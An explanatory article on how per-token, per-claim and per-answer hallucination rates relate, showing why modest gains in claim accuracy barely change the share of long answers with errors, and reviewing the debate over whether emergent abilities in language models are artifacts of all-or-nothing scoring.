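# Why small accuracy gains can leave the hallucination rate of long answers unchanged

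## Errors per token, per claim and per answer

A large language model is a computer system that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. People ask such models to explain a law, summarize a field of research or write a biography, and the answers often run to several paragraphs. Most of the statements in them may be right, but some may be false and sound just as fluent and confident. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

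A model's hallucination rate depends on whether a tester counts wrong words, false statements, or whole answers that contain at least one false statement. These counts tend to rise and fall together, but not in proportion. A model can make a fifth fewer false statements than its predecessor and still put at least one into nearly every long answer, so a test that grades whole answers will show almost no progress. This happens because the probability that an answer contains at least one false statement rises with the number of statements in it.

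### How a language model writes

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one and adds it to the text the model uses to compute the next step. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, takes 500 steps.

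None of these steps includes a check against the facts. Web search and similar tools can supply sources, but a model can misread a source it finds, as Sharpton and colleagues note. Some kinds of error are also much more likely than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a trained model rarely gets them wrong. A particular person's birthday may appear there once or not at all, and the model can't work it out from a pattern, so it is likely to give a wrong date in the correct format.

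Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. Many tests need a slightly wider definition because they compare an answer with a fixed set of documents, which may neither confirm nor contradict what the model wrote. For these tests, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, so testers usually break it up before they check it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did this in *FActScore* with biographies of 183 people, written by three systems of that time. Human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, starting from a language model's draft. Other annotators then looked for support for each statement in Wikipedia. Many later authors call these statements claims.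 A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check separately from the rest.

Even short texts contained many claims. The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words and 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A single verdict on a whole text hides more than a verdict on each sentence. In one illustration, Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the claims in one text and 10.0% in another, yet both texts score zero under a rule that requires every claim to be supported.

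Four quantities describe the errors in a set of answers:

- the per-token error rate, *e*, which is the chance that a single token is wrong;
- the claim-level error rate, *p*, which is the share of claims that are false;
- the number of claims per answer, *n*;
- the response-level error rate, *R*, which is the share of whole answers that contain at least one false claim.

Suppose a model's entire answer is "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912." She won the chemistry prize in 1911. The answer has about thirty tokens and the error may be in only one of them, so the token error rate is about 3%. A tester who counts four claims (the birthplace, the birth year and the two dated prizes) will mark one as false, a claim error rate of 25%. A tester who scores whole answers will mark this one as wrong, an error rate of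 100%.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports *p*, *n* and *R* for eight systems that look up legal texts before answering. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a system that combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with a keyword search method averaged 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinations, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. *R* alone does not distinguish this system from two others, which also had an *R* of 20.1% but made fewer claims per answer and hallucinated a larger share of them. One used the model Mixtral-8x7B and averaged 10.1 claims per answer, with 3.4% of them hallucinated; the other used GPT-4 and averaged 6.9 claims, with 3.0% hallucinated.

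The figures also depend on what the tester treats as false. Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the legal text contradicts it or does not support it. Under this rule, GPT-5 with a different search method has a response-level hallucination rate of 36.2% on the GDPR questions, but the rate is 5.3% if only contradicted claims count.

Dividing the same text into a different number of claims also changes its factuality score, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. A tester could split the sentence about Marie Curie into six claims by separating each prize from its date, which would lower *p* from 25% to 17%. The answer would still contain one false claim. Values of *p* from two tests are therefore comparable only if both tests split answers in much the same way.

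Researchers still use both the claim and the whole answer as units. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in conversations, samples five claims from each response in most subjects. For computer code, it flags the whole response because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the context. In their theoretical paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat any response containing a falsehood as an error. They add that degrees of hallucination, based on the number of errors, would be natural to consider for open-ended requests such as a biography.

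### Why a wrong token is not a false claim

A computer can count a model's tokens without human judgement. Measuring errors per token works well for some tasks, such as addition, where each problem has one correct answer and a program can compare the model's output with it digit by digit. It works less well for prose, because many different sequences of tokens would be equally correct.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of two answers, "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris". They state the same fact, but methods that work on token probabilities score them differently because the wording differs. Conversely, a small change of wording can reverse a fact. Hoche and colleagues altered only the key fact in each of a set of correct answers. A general-purpose text-similarity program gave the pairs of correct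 and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum, even though the answers in each pair contradicted each other.

Token probabilities combine a model's uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the information itself. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates these three and notes that a different order of claims or a different synonym does not make a text less factual.

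There is also no fixed ratio of wrong tokens to false claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the phrase "born in 2002", only the final token may be incorrect. That one token is enough to make the claim false, while an invented surname may take up four or five tokens and still make only one false claim. Most tokens carry no checkable detail. Obeso and colleagues train a detector on names, dates, citations and similar items, and the tokens outside such items greatly outnumber those inside them. A model could therefore halve its per-token error rate through better phrasing without changing its share of false claims.

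For factual error, the claim is the better unit because it is the smallest piece of an answer that is true or false. But Min and colleagues give every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death, and they assume that the reference source is enough to decide whether each claim is true. These weaknesses affect judgments of how serious an error is, but they do not affect the calculation of *R* from *p*.

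### From the claim to the whole answer

Suppose that every claim has the same chance *p* of being false and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim does not change the chance of an error in another. Independence is the simplest case, but real answers don't satisfy it, since false claims often cluster.

One claim is then true with probability 1 − *p*. Two claims are both true with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and all *n* claims are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Every other answer contains at least one false claim, so

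R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with *n* claims, each with probability *p* of being false, contains *np* false claims on average. Cutting *p* by a fifth therefore cuts the average number of false claims per answer by a fifth, whatever the starting point. The formula holds even when errors are related, because averages still add.

*R* and *np* differ even in an answer with only two claims. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, the expected number of false claims, *np*, is 0.2. The chance of at least one false claim, *R*, is 19% rather than 20%, because both claims are false in 1% of answers, and each of those answers counts twice in *np* but once in *R*. In longer answers, this repeated counting grows until it accounts for most of *np*. The table gives the results for an answer with 50 claims.

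| Share of claims that are false (*p*) | Expected false claims per answer (*np*) | Answers with at least one false claim (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 8% | 4 | 98.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Fifty claims is not an extreme case. At the density that Min and colleagues found in biographies, they would fill about 200 words.

In a test with 200 such answers, or 10,000 claims, a model with *p* at 10% makes about 1,000 false claims, and a model with *p* at 8% makes about 800. This 20% reduction raises the number of answers without any error only from about one to about three.

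The same formula applies to tokens if *e* replaces *p* and *n* becomes the number of tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens that must all be right, a per-token error rate of 1% gives a response-level rate of 99.3%, 0.8% gives 98.2%, and 0.1% gives 39.4%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this version to explain apparently sudden jumps in the abilities of larger models. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to applying it to long texts because, they argue, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context.

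These percentages are very close to those for 50 claims at 10%, 8% and 1%. When the error rate is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is approximately exp(−*np*), where *np* is the expected number of errors. Fifty claims at 10% and 500 tokens at 1% both yield five expected errors, so they give almost the same *R*. The response-level rate therefore depends mainly on *np*, and how it behaves depends on the size of *np* relative to 1.

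### Three ranges

When *np* is well above 1, nearly every answer contains a false claim, so *R* is saturated, or close to its upper limit of 100%. Lowering *p* then mostly takes an answer from, say, five false claims to four, and the answer still counts as wrong. Even a large improvement in *p* can leave *R* almost unchanged. In the 2023 biographies, Wikipedia did not support 57.5% of the claims by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, including claims irrelevant to the person. For PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, the figure was 28.5%. But InstructGPT made 26 claims per biography and PerplexityAI made 41, so the formula puts *R* above 99.99% for both.

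When *np* is near 1, answers with no false claims and answers with one are both common, and a change in *p* noticeably changes *R*, though by a smaller proportion. The reductions reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* differ in this way. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors.

When *np* is well below 1, hardly any answers contain more than one false claim, so double counting is negligible and *R* is close to *np*. At *p* = 0.1% and 50 claims, for example, *np* is 5% and *R* is 4.9%. Cutting *p* by a given proportion therefore cuts *R* by nearly the same proportion.

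The next table applies one improvement, a 20% cut in the share of false claims, to answers of 50 claims in each range.

| Starting *p* | Starting *np* | *R* before | *R* after | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 2% | 1 | 63.6% | 55.4% | 8.2 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1.0 | 20% |

Small accuracy gains therefore leave the hallucination rate of long answers almost unchanged only in the saturated range, where *R* falls by too little for most tests to detect. The fall of one percentage point in the last row is no larger than the fall in the first, but it removes a fifth of the flawed answers.

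Progress is still possible under saturation, but accuracy must improve a lot before the share of answers with false claims falls noticeably. A model that makes 50 claims per answer with *p* at 10% must reduce *p* to about 1.4%, roughly a seventh of its starting value, before half of its answers are free of false claims.

### Where an improvement moves *R* most

A very small change in *p* changes *R* by *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. With 50 claims, this multiplier is about 0.3 at *p* = 10% and about 31 at *p* = 1%, and it approaches 50 as *p* approaches zero. Reducing *p* by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers *R* by about 0.03 percentage points when *p* is 10% and by about 3 when *p* is 1%.

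Developers more often describe improvements in proportional terms, such as 20% fewer false claims. For a small proportional cut, the relevant multiplier is the slope times *p*:

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This expression is also the probability that an answer contains exactly one false claim. The two are equal because a small improvement corrects a few scattered false claims, and a correction makes an answer fully accurate only if the answer had no other error. With 50 claims and *p* at 10%, just 2.9% of answers contain exactly one false claim, compared with 37% when *p* is 2%.

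The expression is largest at *p* = 1/*n*, where the expected number of false claims is exactly 1. For an answer of 50 claims, this is the 2% in the middle row of the table, where *R* is 63.6%. The value of *R* at *p* = 1/*n* changes little with length and settles at about 63% for long answers.

Larger cuts in the share of false claims have their greatest effect when *np* starts somewhat higher. In a long answer, halving that share lowers *R* the most when *np* starts at about 1.4, and *R* then falls from about 75% to about 50%.

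## Arithmetic in the GPT-3 models: the 2023 analysis of emergent abilities

The formula for *R* also applies to arithmetic, where an answer is right only if every digit is right. When OpenAI tested models of increasing size on sums and products, the small ones failed nearly every hard problem and the largest solved many of them. Some researchers concluded that large models gain abilities that nobody could predict from smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues instead proposed that the models had improved steadily and that the scoring rule hid most of the improvement until the models were large. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

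### Sudden jumps in all-or-nothing scores

GPT-3 was a family of eight models that ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the values that a model learns during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the family, includes tests on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The scoring was all-or-nothing, so an output got credit only if every part of it was right.

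None of the six smallest models scored above 11.9% on two-digit addition, even with solved examples in the prompt. The model with 13 billion parameters scored 55.5%, and the one with 175 billion scored 100%. The largest model also solved 25.5% of four-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications, while every smaller model scored below 10% on both.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it. They reported that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. Their other examples include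 unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and a broad test of academic knowledge. They also warned that risks could emerge similarly, which is one reason the claim attracted attention in AI safety.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule as a possible cause. They wrote that exact matching on long outputs "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". In six tasks they examined, the small models' predictions improved with size while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer, and in three tasks with written answers, even under scores that give partial credit.

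### How a steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer and colleagues start from a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and 50% gives about 0.69.

Many experiments have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law. For a model with *N* parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write

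loss = (N/c)ᵅ

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so that a larger *N* gives a lower loss. They use this form as an illustration, and their argument needs only a smooth and predictable fall.

The second step turns the loss back into a probability. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the chance that the model produces the correct token is

1 − e = exp(−loss)

where *e* is the per-token error rate. This chance rises smoothly towards 100% as the model grows.

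The third step brings in the scoring rule. If an answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

accuracy = (1 − e)ᴸ = exp(−L × loss)

This is 1 − *R* from the formula for whole answers, with tokens in place of claims.

The alternative is a partial-credit score, which rises with each part that is right. Schaeffer and colleagues chose one based on token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct answer. If the correct answer is 9724 and the model writes 9714, the distance is 1 when each digit is a token. The expected distance is approximately

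edit distance ≈ L × e

A fall in the per-token error rate therefore lowers the edit distance in proportion, at every level of performance.

The table shows an invented example in which the answer has five tokens and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
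| 100 million | 2.4 | 9% | 0.0006% | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 30% | 0.25% | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.6 | 55% | 5.0% | 2.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 0.7 |

The first tenfold increase in size and the increase from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters each remove about one wrong token per answer, but the first raises accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point and the second raises it by 17 points. Nothing unusual happens to the model at about 10 billion parameters, since its loss halves there as it does everywhere else. Accuracy alone, however, would make the model look unable to do the task until it reached that size.

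Edit distance is proportional to the per-token error rate, but it does not fall in a straight line as model size increases. In the table, it falls by 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6 tokens between successive model sizes. The fall is still gradual enough to extrapolate from the smaller models to the larger ones, which is what matters for the argument.

Schaeffer and colleagues name two further causes of apparent jumps. A test may have too few questions to measure the low accuracy of small models, and researchers may have tested too few large models to see the shape of the curve. The GPT-3 family, for example, has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise across that gap would look like a single step.

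### The tests on GPT-3

The explanation makes three predictions. Replacing an all-or-nothing score with a partial-credit score should turn a jump into a gradual improvement. A larger test should show that small models have some accuracy even under the all-or-nothing score. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall by a roughly constant factor for each extra token, and edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length.

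Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered to outside users. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

Under the all-or-nothing score, both tasks showed the familiar jump when the correct answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually from the smallest model to the largest. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the score. This comparison is the strongest part of the evidence, although *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that an answer one token away from correct can be off by 7,000.

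The 2023 analysis tested the second prediction with additional problems, which made it possible to measure much lower levels of accuracy. All four models, including those that had seemed unable to do the tasks, then scored above chance on both. Accuracy fell approximately geometrically as the answers grew longer, as the third prediction required, and edit distance rose approximately in proportion to length.

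An older experiment had already found that larger models came gradually closer to the right answer. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports the probabilities that GPT-3 models of different sizes gave to possible answers to "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave more weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest put most of the probability on the correct answer. Scoring only the final answer would count the first two groups as equally wrong.

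However, the tests cover only four model sizes, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A smooth curve can pass through four points even if performance changes abruptly somewhere between them. The tests show that partial credit removes the visible jump in these two tasks, but not that performance would be smooth at every size in between.

### BIG-Bench and image models

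Other companies had reported emergent abilities in models that outsiders could not use, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed those models' published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. They reasoned that if emergence came from the models, it should appear under every reasonable scoring method for a given task, but if it came from the scoring, it should appear mainly under certain methods.

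The 2023 analysis first applied a formula from BIG-Bench that looks for sudden changes. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by a typical change from one model size to the next. The score is high when most of these changes are small and one is very large. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence.

Because this formula can only suggest emergence, they also used a list of cases Jason Wei had labelled by hand. These cases involved four of the 39 metrics, and two of the four accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact string match, an all-or-nothing score for written output. The other was multiple choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

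The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how often researchers used each metric. If they scored most tasks with one of these two metrics, most emergent cases would involve them even if the choice of metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other scores did not show the jumps.

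The 2023 analysis also suggests that some cases of emergence may be flukes, since a search through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up a few odd curves by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families multiply to 88,000. That is still large enough for the concern to be reasonable.

Multiple choice grade can produce a jump even when errors don't compound. Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 30%, 40%, 49% and 51%. The first three models score 0 and the fourth scores 1, although the probability rises least between the third and fourth. If the probability of the correct option passes 50% at a similar model size on many questions, the average score also jumps.

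The Brier score avoids this cutoff. With two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct one, so lower is better. The four models in the example score 0.49, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown emergence under multiple choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes that this result is evidence against emergence.

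Exact string match is the relevant case for long answers because it requires many separate parts to be right at once. The multiple-choice results support the broader claim that the scoring method can create a jump, but they do not test the formula for *R*.

In the last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure and looked for scores that would produce emergence in image models, for which they knew of no reports of it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

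In two other experiments, networks classified groups of images, and a group counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly. One experiment used sequences of up to five handwritten characters, and the other used sets of digits. In both, accuracy on single images rose smoothly, while accuracy on whole groups showed a jump. If errors are independent, raising a network's accuracy on single images from 60% to 80% and then to 95% raises its chance of getting ten out of ten from 0.6% to 11% and then to 60%.

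These experiments prove that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in the literature. Showing that requires comparing scores on the original outputs, as with GPT-3 and LaMDA.

### Assumptions and slips in the derivation

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that every token has the same error rate, though they state that both assumptions are false. They assume independence because the resulting curves resemble the published ones, and say that modelling how errors depend on one another is beyond the scope of their work.

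In multiplication, the error rate can differ greatly from one digit to the next. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two later models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, were right more than 95% of the time on the first and last digits of a product, but only about 10% of the time on digits in the middle. If the digits of a four-digit answer had accuracies of 95%, 10%, 10% and 95%, the average would be 52.5%, and the constant-rate formula would predict that 7.6% of answers are fully correct. Multiplying the four accuracies gives 0.9%. When digits are independent, unequal error rates always make a fully correct answer less likely than the average rate implies.

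Token errors don't have to be independent for accuracy to follow the kind of curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) write the chance of a correct answer as a product of conditional probabilities: the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given the first, and so on. This rule holds whether or not errors are related. It gives the same kind of curve if only one sequence of tokens is correct and the loss on each of its tokens falls towards zero according to the same power law. Requiring the power law to hold for the answer's own tokens is a stronger condition than requiring a smooth fall in average loss on ordinary text.

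How loss translates into accuracy also depends on how the software selects tokens. If it samples each token from the model's probabilities, the chance of a correct token is exp(−loss). If it always takes the most probable token, the output is right whenever the correct token ranks first, which introduces a cutoff like the one in multiple-choice scoring. The GPT-3 tests used both methods.

A token can also contain more than one digit. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's vocabulary allows "123" to be encoded as one, two or three tokens. The number of digits in an answer is therefore only a rough guide to the number of steps at which a model can make a mistake.

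In the preprint's appendix, which derives the two scores, Schaeffer and colleagues define the per-token error rate *e* correctly but mistakenly give the expected edit distance as *L*(1 − *e*), which is the expected number of correct tokens. The correct expression is *L* × *e*. For five tokens and an error rate of 10%, the printed formula gives 4.5 errors instead of 0.5. The NeurIPS version repeats the mistake, although the main text of both versions has the correct formula.

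Both versions also treat the number of positions with a wrong token as a minimum for the edit distance, when it is closer to a maximum. Suppose the correct answer is 12345 and the model writes 2345. Every position is wrong, but the edit distance is only 1 because adding one digit at the front corrects the answer.

The appendix derives the formula for accuracy using an unnecessary approximation. It averages the logarithm of accuracy and then exponentiates the result, which the authors describe as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". A single answer scores 0 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so this average is not even finite if the model can make mistakes. If errors are independent and the error rate is constant, the chance that all *L* tokens are right is exactly (1 − *e*)ᴸ, provided that the output has the right length. None of these slips changes the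 experimental results, which used measured scores.

### Resolution and the size of a test

The resolution of a test is the smallest difference in accuracy it can detect, which Schaeffer and colleagues set at one divided by the number of questions. The original GPT-3 tests each had 2,000 problems, so they could record accuracy only in steps of 0.05 percentage points. The smallest model in the invented example above, with an accuracy of 0.0006%, would get about one problem in 160,000 right on average, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 2,000.

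Hu and colleagues measured such low success rates by having a model answer the same question repeatedly, rather than by adding questions. The model kept trying until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times, and they estimated its chance of success from the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with model size. The researchers used results from smaller models to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters on a programming test to within 0.05%. On some other tasks, success rose faster than their standard formula allowed.

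The same problem arises when testers count the long answers that contain no false claims. In the earlier test of 200 answers with 50 claims each, an improved model that lowers *p* from 10% to 8% raises the expected number of flawless answers from about 1 to about 3. Each flawless answer adds half a percentage point to the score, so the expected improvement is about two of these steps.

Chance can easily hide a difference of two answers. If errors are independent, the older model has a 36% chance of producing no flawless answers, and the newer one has a 4% chance. In roughly one such test in five, the newer model would produce no more flawless answers than the older one. The count of false claims is much more informative, because its fall from about 1,000 to about 800 is about five times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a comparison.

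A larger test would be more likely to find a statistically significant difference between these two models. For an 80% chance of finding one, a tester would need about 1,500 answers from each model if the test counted only flawless answers, or about 64 answers (3,200 claims) from each if it counted false claims. The test would need more than 64 answers if false claims cluster within answers, because claims from the same answer then provide less independent information.

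Testing more answers makes the measurement of *R* more precise, but it does not make the improvement in *R* any larger. Even with a million answers, the measured fall would be only from 99.5% to 98.5%. Poor resolution and saturation often occur together, but they are different problems. Collecting more data fixes poor resolution but not saturation, which results from requiring every claim to be true.

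### What the authors do not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the emergent abilities reported in earlier papers "appear to be mirages induced by researcher analyses". They allow that other abilities may really emerge abruptly, and they discuss two theories of how that could happen. In one, the power law itself changes at certain sizes. In the other, a model learns many separate skills and can do a task only once it has all the skills the task requires.

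The researchers made their claim more cautious between versions. In the preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the NeurIPS version they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the NeurIPS wording, since the researchers could examine the outputs of only a few model families. They list this as a limitation and name Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla among the models they could not test.

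They also acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that they knew of no studies of whether human judgement has a similar cutoff. An engineer who needs a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five, and someone who relies on every statement in a medical summary may reasonably care more about *R* than about *p*. An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one for such a reader, even though it hides gradual progress.

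The paper covers arithmetic, BIG-Bench tasks and image models but did not measure hallucination, so applying it to long factual answers is an inference. The mathematics carries over most reliably, because it applies to any score that requires many parts to be right. The link to model size is less certain, because model-written biographies can vary in which facts they include and how many, and a model's loss also reflects tokens that only affect phrasing.

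If the share of false claims does fall steadily, *R* should follow the same kind of curve as the error rate in arithmetic. Suppose each new model halves *p*, starting from 16%, and every answer contains 50 independent claims. *R* then falls from nearly 100% to 98.5%, 87.0%, 63.6% and 39.5%. The first halving would look like almost no progress and the third like a sudden improvement, although *p* fell by the same proportion each time.

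## Whether partial-credit scores can stand in for all-or-nothing scores

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance, which gives partial credit, a sudden jump in performance became gradual improvement. Critics object to generalizing from this result because users may need a fully correct answer, some jumps remain under partial credit, and a smooth score may not predict the all-or-nothing score that people care about.

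### When only a complete answer is useful

Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied to critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under a different score, but argues that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He also wants benchmarks to measure the behaviour people care about, because researchers build models to do well on them.

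Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* presents the intuition behind partial credit. For the problem 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34, and a score that marks both wrong doesn't capture a real difference between two models.

Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* takes a position between these two. Barak imagines an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height increases continuously, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete can jump about a metre. In a second example, someone tosses several coins and succeeds only if all land heads. With 20 coins, the chance of success is 1% if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, 12% at 90%, and 82% at 99%.

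Barak argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, resemble the coins because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. People may also not know how to divide a task into simpler parts until they have solved it. A developer could then forecast a model's loss exactly without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

None of this refutes the 2023 explanation of why the curves jump. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the task and the metric as separate choices in designing a benchmark, and they advise anyone who chooses accuracy to collect enough data to measure it well. They agree with Barak on the mathematics of compounding. His point about unknown parts is harder to answer, because using the formula requires knowing both the number of parts and the error rate of each. When a model adds numbers, the parts are digits, but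 the parts of a factual answer are claims, which a tester can list only after the model has written the answer.

### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Wei and colleagues tried every metric that BIG-Bench provided on the three written tasks whose scores still jumped under partial credit. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words and phrases that match a reference answer.

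A partial-credit score can still change sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues list one version of ROUGE among the nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, and in their simulations it falls steeply as the per-token error rate rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU has a similar weakness because its standard version counts matching sequences of up to four words, and a four-word sequence matches only if all four words do. If errors are independent, raising the share of correct words from 50% to 80% raises the share of matching four-word sequences from 6% to 41%.

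All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain everything that Wei and colleagues found. On arithmetic, word unscrambling and a phonetic spelling task, the loss also began to improve faster at about the model size where the all-or-nothing score jumped. Loss has no cutoff and does not require a whole answer to be right, so the scoring rule cannot explain that change.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues ran a larger test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, each for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve tasks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They plotted performance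 against training loss instead of model size.

Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which has math word problems. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token. The threshold applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, because both affect the loss.

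For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also calculated two scores without a cutoff, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this did not mean the models were getting better at answering the questions. Their version of the score adds the squared errors for all four options. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% gets an average score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, which is better, although it is no better at identifying the correct answers. They therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing, and the models did better than that only after the loss had fallen below the threshold.

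Poor resolution is unlikely to explain the flat part of the MMLU curve. The test has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points. The question format probably isn't the cause either, since performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks with a threshold are harder than the others.

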